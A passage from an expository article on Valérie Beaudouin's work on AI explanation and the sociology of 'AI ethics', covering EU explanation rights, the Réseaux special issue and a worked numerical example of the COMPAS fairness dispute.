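European law has since moved in a similar direction. In 2020 the authors cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the source of a right to an explanation of an automated decision. They relied on a recital, which is part of the law's preamble and not binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the resulting dispute, in which some scholars replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice.

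The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but need not disclose the algorithm itself. If it invokes trade secrets, an authority or court weighs the interests involved, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law.

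The phone contract would have cost ten euros a month, which might seem to justify only a light explanation under the 2020 framework, although a wrong credit score can harm someone well beyond one contract. The court made the explanation a right and confined the weighing of interests to deciding what the company must disclose. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the EU's consumer credit directive uses wording similar to the GDPR's, so the same reasoning may extend to loans.

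The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a further right in Article 86. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would cover the assessment of loan applications. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

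The postponed rules will apply to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that these rules classify as high-risk, so people can probably make little use of it before the end of 2027.

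The programme's website still presented the three steps in 2026, but the technical part is now more dated than the rest. Most of the tools in the 2020 report assign importance to the inputs of a system that classifies or predicts. Researchers now also examine the internal workings of large language models, though as of late 2026 they cannot fully explain how such a model arrives at an answer. A language model can also produce a fluent list of reasons on request. Those reasons may not correspond to the computation behind the answer, which is the same weakness the authors found in post hoc tools. Someone contesting a decision could therefore end up arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

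## Field research on AI ethics at EHESS

Beaudouin moved to EHESS between spring 2021 and summer 2022. Télécom Paris was still introducing her as its sociology professor in April 2021. A call for papers with a deadline of 1 September 2022 lists her at EHESS and its research centre CEMS, which studies social movements. The programme of a conference that October, EHESS's *L'IA au prisme des sciences humaines et sociales* (2022), gives the same affiliation and lists her on the scientific committee. She was a director of studies by February 2025, according to Inalco's *AI, society and cultural sciences* (2025). The online review Polytechnique Insights still presents her as a professor at Télécom Paris, although she is now a visiting professor there.

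### "AI ethics" as something to study

Beaudouin wrote the call for a special issue of *Réseaux* with Julia Velkovska, who was then at SENSE, the laboratory Beaudouin had once headed. The same journal had published their newsgroup study in 1999. *« Éthique de l'IA »* describes "AI ethics" as a catch-all term. People now use "AI" loosely for digital technologies in general, and "AI ethics" for everything about algorithms that isn't technical, including their uses, their social consequences and the laws that might govern them. The main questions under the label are biased training data, opaque decisions, surveillance and the manipulation of opinions. These problems don't necessarily occur together. A facial recognition system that was equally accurate for everyone and fully explained could still be a surveillance problem.

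Beaudouin and Velkovska think the AI world did most to bring these questions together under one name. In their account, insiders such as Cathy O'Neil and Jean-Louis Dessalles were the first to warn of the dangers. The media then passed on the warnings and sometimes distorted them, playing on fears of robot lawyers and killer robots and on distrust of unfair machines. By 2020, think tanks, expert groups and large digital companies had published more than a hundred reports meant to "enlighten" or steer legislators. France's pilot committee on digital ethics, created in 2019, started with chatbots, autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. The programme of a 2024 EHESS study day, *Éthique de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, describes AI ethics as a "response" that the AI world proposed to guard against risks and to influence regulation.

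One of the lines that Beaudouin and Velkovska quote as an example of media distrust, however, comes from ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica's journalists had analysed the data themselves rather than passing on a warning from insiders, and their article appeared some months before O'Neil's book and two years before Dessalles's. AI researchers had more influence afterwards, when they turned the journalists' accusation into a mathematical problem.

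In their call, Beaudouin and Velkovska complain mainly that so few people had gone to see how "AI ethics" works in practice. Researchers had compared and criticised the reports, but Beaudouin and Velkovska wanted to know who produces this discourse, how it circulates, and what people do with it in lobbying, marketing or managing a design project. Their approach is close to the sociology of uses, but it studies how people use a phrase rather than a technology. Researchers can't answer such questions by reading the documents, because a company may publish a principle of fairness that its engineers never look at.

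Later work on the documents has the same limit. For *Mapping AI ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) assembled 436 charters and manifestos and analysed their contents quantitatively. Such a collection can show which themes recur, but not whether anyone changed a system because of them. The project, known as MapAIE, is sometimes close to Beaudouin's subject, but she is not one of its four authors.

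### The special issue of *Réseaux*

The call set out two lines of inquiry. The first was about public controversies: where talk about AI ethics comes from, who voices it, what part it plays in the media, politics and science, and whether it can become a "public problem", meaning one that people expect the authorities to deal with. The second was about particular systems, from design to use, in fields such as medicine, policing and justice. For these systems, Beaudouin and Velkovska asked how designers consider ethical questions, and in particular how they translate a moral principle into a statistical indicator.

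A study of lobbying examines what people do with the words "AI ethics", while a study of a hospital testing new software examines difficulties that a sociologist may call ethical even if nobody at the hospital does. The call covers both, which makes the issue more varied but also stretches a label that the call itself criticises as too broad.

Issue 240 came out in 2023 and opened with a 19-page introduction by Beaudouin and Velkovska (2023), *'Ethics of AI' field research*. *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'espace public* (Bellon and Velkovska, 2023) dealt with controversies and investigated how AI went from a scientific field to a public problem. Other contributors did their research in workplaces.

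Camille Girard-Chanudet wrote about people who annotate training data, labeling the examples from which a system learns. Her title quotes one worry about the job: "But the algo, it's going to mimic our mistakes!" From this perspective, bias depends partly on how annotators do their work. If two annotators label the same kind of case differently, the system has no correct answer to learn, and someone has to decide which of them is right.

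According to the abstract published by the Université de Poitiers, Gérald Gaglio and Alain Loute described four radiology workplaces that were dealing with AI-based detection software, and used the idea of an experiment to analyse how ethical issues emerge there. They distinguished experiments in technology, experiments with technology and "tacit" experiments. If some issues emerge only once radiologists are trying out the software, no charter written beforehand can list them all. For the same reason, the description of the context, which is the first step of the 2020 framework, may need revising after people have used the system for a while.

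Louis Vuarin and Véronique Steyer examined the principle of explainability and how organisations apply it once they have adopted it. The 2020 report, by contrast, had proposed how an organisation should choose an explanation.

### The COMPAS affair

Beaudouin's article in the issue, written with Winston Maxwell, is about the dispute that ProPublica started. Cairn.info's *Winston Maxwell* gives its English title as "Predicting risk in criminal justice in the United States: The ProPublica-COMPAS case", with the subtitle "Ethics of AI in action". The call had mentioned COMPAS as an example of a system to follow from design to use, but at the study day the article was in the session on controversies.

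Courts across the United States used COMPAS to help decide whether a defendant awaiting trial was too dangerous to release on bail, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) explained in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. According to ProPublica, judges in nine states also received risk assessments of this kind at sentencing.

ProPublica studied the scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were unfair to black defendants, because COMPAS wrongly marked them as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the software, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the tool performed.

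Small numbers show how both could be right. Suppose that software sorts two groups of 100 defendants into high and low risk, and that the police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 40 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 60 | 40 |
| Rearrested among these | 42 (70%) | 28 (70%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 40 | 60 |
| Rearrested among these | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
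| Not rearrested, whole group | 50 | 60 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk among these | 18 (36%) | 12 (20%) |

The software is fair by Northpointe's standard because each label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, 70% for "high-risk" and 20% for "low-risk". It is unfair by ProPublica's standard because the error rates differ. Among people who are not rearrested, the software labels 36% of group A high-risk, compared with 20% of group B. The opposite error favours group A. Among people who are rearrested, the software labels 16% of group A low-risk (8 of 50), compared with 30% of group B (12 of 40).

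The gap follows from the arithmetic. In any group, the share of harmless people whom the software wrongly labels high-risk is the product of three things:

`(rearrested ÷ not rearrested) × (wrong high-risk labels ÷ correct ones) × share of the rearrested labelled high-risk`

For group A this is 50/50 × 18/42 × 42/50, or 36%. For group B it is 40/60 × 12/28 × 28/40, or 20%. The middle term is the same because the high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. The first term is larger in group A because the police rearrest more of its members, so the result is also larger unless the software labels a smaller share of those rearrested as high-risk.

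Someone could try to fix this by moving people in group A from high to low risk until only 20% of its harmless members are mislabeled. That requires moving 8 harmless people. But the software can't identify them, and only three in ten of the people it labels high-risk are harmless, so it would have to move about 27 people at random. About 19 of them would be rearrested. The low-risk label in group A would then cover 67 people, of whom 27, or 40%, would be rearrested. In group B the rearrest rate for that label would still be 20%, so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret it.

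If the groups are racial, the repair also raises a legal difficulty. US law treats race as a "protected attribute", which Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* defines as one on which decisions may not legally discriminate. Giving two people with the same score different labels because of their race looks like such discrimination. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same rearrest rate or the software makes no mistakes. In Broward County, black defendants had a higher rearrest rate and the software made many mistakes.

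Better explanations would not have settled the matter either, because a person could know exactly how the software computes its scores and still have to choose between the two standards. *This Thing Called Fairness* gives due process as a reason for Northpointe's standard, since it requires that judges be able to interpret the scores. The reason for ProPublica's standard is that the people harmed by a wrong label are those who would not have reoffended.

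Both standards also depend on what counts as reoffending. The data record arrests, and police don't arrest everyone who commits an offence. Suppose that in the example they catch five in six of the reoffenders in group A but only two in three of those in group B. Then 60 people in each group reoffended, and the difference between 50 and 40 comes entirely from policing. A score that predicts rearrest accurately would still exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups.

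*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) found that ProPublica's study was among the works cited most often in the AI ethics papers it examined, but that many of them mentioned the study or its data only in passing. Most did not discuss what reoffending means in a society that expects it of some people more than others. It also argues that efforts to make risk-scoring algorithms fairer help to keep a punitive system going and leave out questions such as how to help convicted people after their release. *This Thing Called Fairness* suggests a more modest alternative. If the worry is that defendants won't turn up in court, reminding them of the date may be enough, without a risk score.

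Beaudouin and Velkovska's question about how a moral principle is translated into a statistical indicator fits COMPAS well. "Treat defendants equally" became two different percentages, and much of the later argument was about those percentages. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, published in 2022, the same year as the call, is an empirical study of how AI ethics is produced, so such studies were not entirely missing. But it worked from published papers, and observing how a judge uses a score, or how engineers choose between definitions of fairness, requires the field research that the call asked for.

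### Study day, round table and seminar

Beaudouin and Velkovska held their study day on the *Réseaux* issue on 31 May 2024, at the Campus Condorcet in Aubervilliers, just outside Paris. Patrice Flichy, the journal's director, was to speak on how journals structure scientific debates, and the roboticist Raja Chatila on the scientific foundations of AI and its ethical questions. The organisers had traced the origins of "AI ethics" to the AI world, and they gave the longest slot of the day to Chatila, who comes from it. Each article had a discussant from outside its team, and Liora Israël of EHESS was the discussant for the COMPAS article.

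In February 2025, as heads of state met in Paris for a summit on AI, Beaudouin was listed as a speaker at a round table supported by Inalco, the French institute for oriental languages. The other four speakers listed were the philosopher Jean Lassègue, who had served with her on the 2022 committee, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, and the linguists François Rastier and Mathieu Valette. In the announcement, the organisers asked whether the prestige of AI might lead to "a form of voluntary servitude" and whether government by AI is compatible with democracy. Two of their questions echoed books by other speakers that were to be discussed at the event. Inalco describes Beaudouin's work as research on the design and uses of the internet and AI, with particular attention to genres of writing.

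For 2025–26 she organised an EHESS seminar, "Social Sciences and Artificial Intelligence", with Jérôme Malois and Camille Roth. It continues a seminar from the previous year and a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2022. According to Paris IAS's *Large-scale qualitative analysis (AI-assisted content analysis)* (2026), the seminar aims to teach social scientists the basics of how AI works, discuss social research about AI, and examine how social scientists use AI in their research.

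The programme pairs most speakers with a discussant. Isabelle Bloch, a co-author of the 2020 report, had the session of 19 December 2025 on hybrid and explainable AI for interpreting medical images, the approach she and her co-authors had hoped would ease the conflict between accuracy and explanation. Étienne Ollion and Samuel Coavoux were to discuss the biases of large language models, and Olessia Kirtchik was to discuss whether the state is becoming "automated". Girard-Chanudet's session, on the chain of work that produces AI, is also listed by the CNRS for 6 March 2026 (*Sur la chaîne de production de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Students were to present their work in two further sessions.

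The session of 16 January 2026 was about using AI to analyse qualitative material on a large scale, a subject related to Beaudouin's first job, at Crédoc. The speakers were Helga Nowotny, a specialist in science and technology studies, and Saadi Lahlou, Beaudouin's co-author at Crédoc, who now heads the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. At Crédoc, the analyst had to work out what each group of answers was about. A language model can now propose that interpretation, which researchers then have to check.
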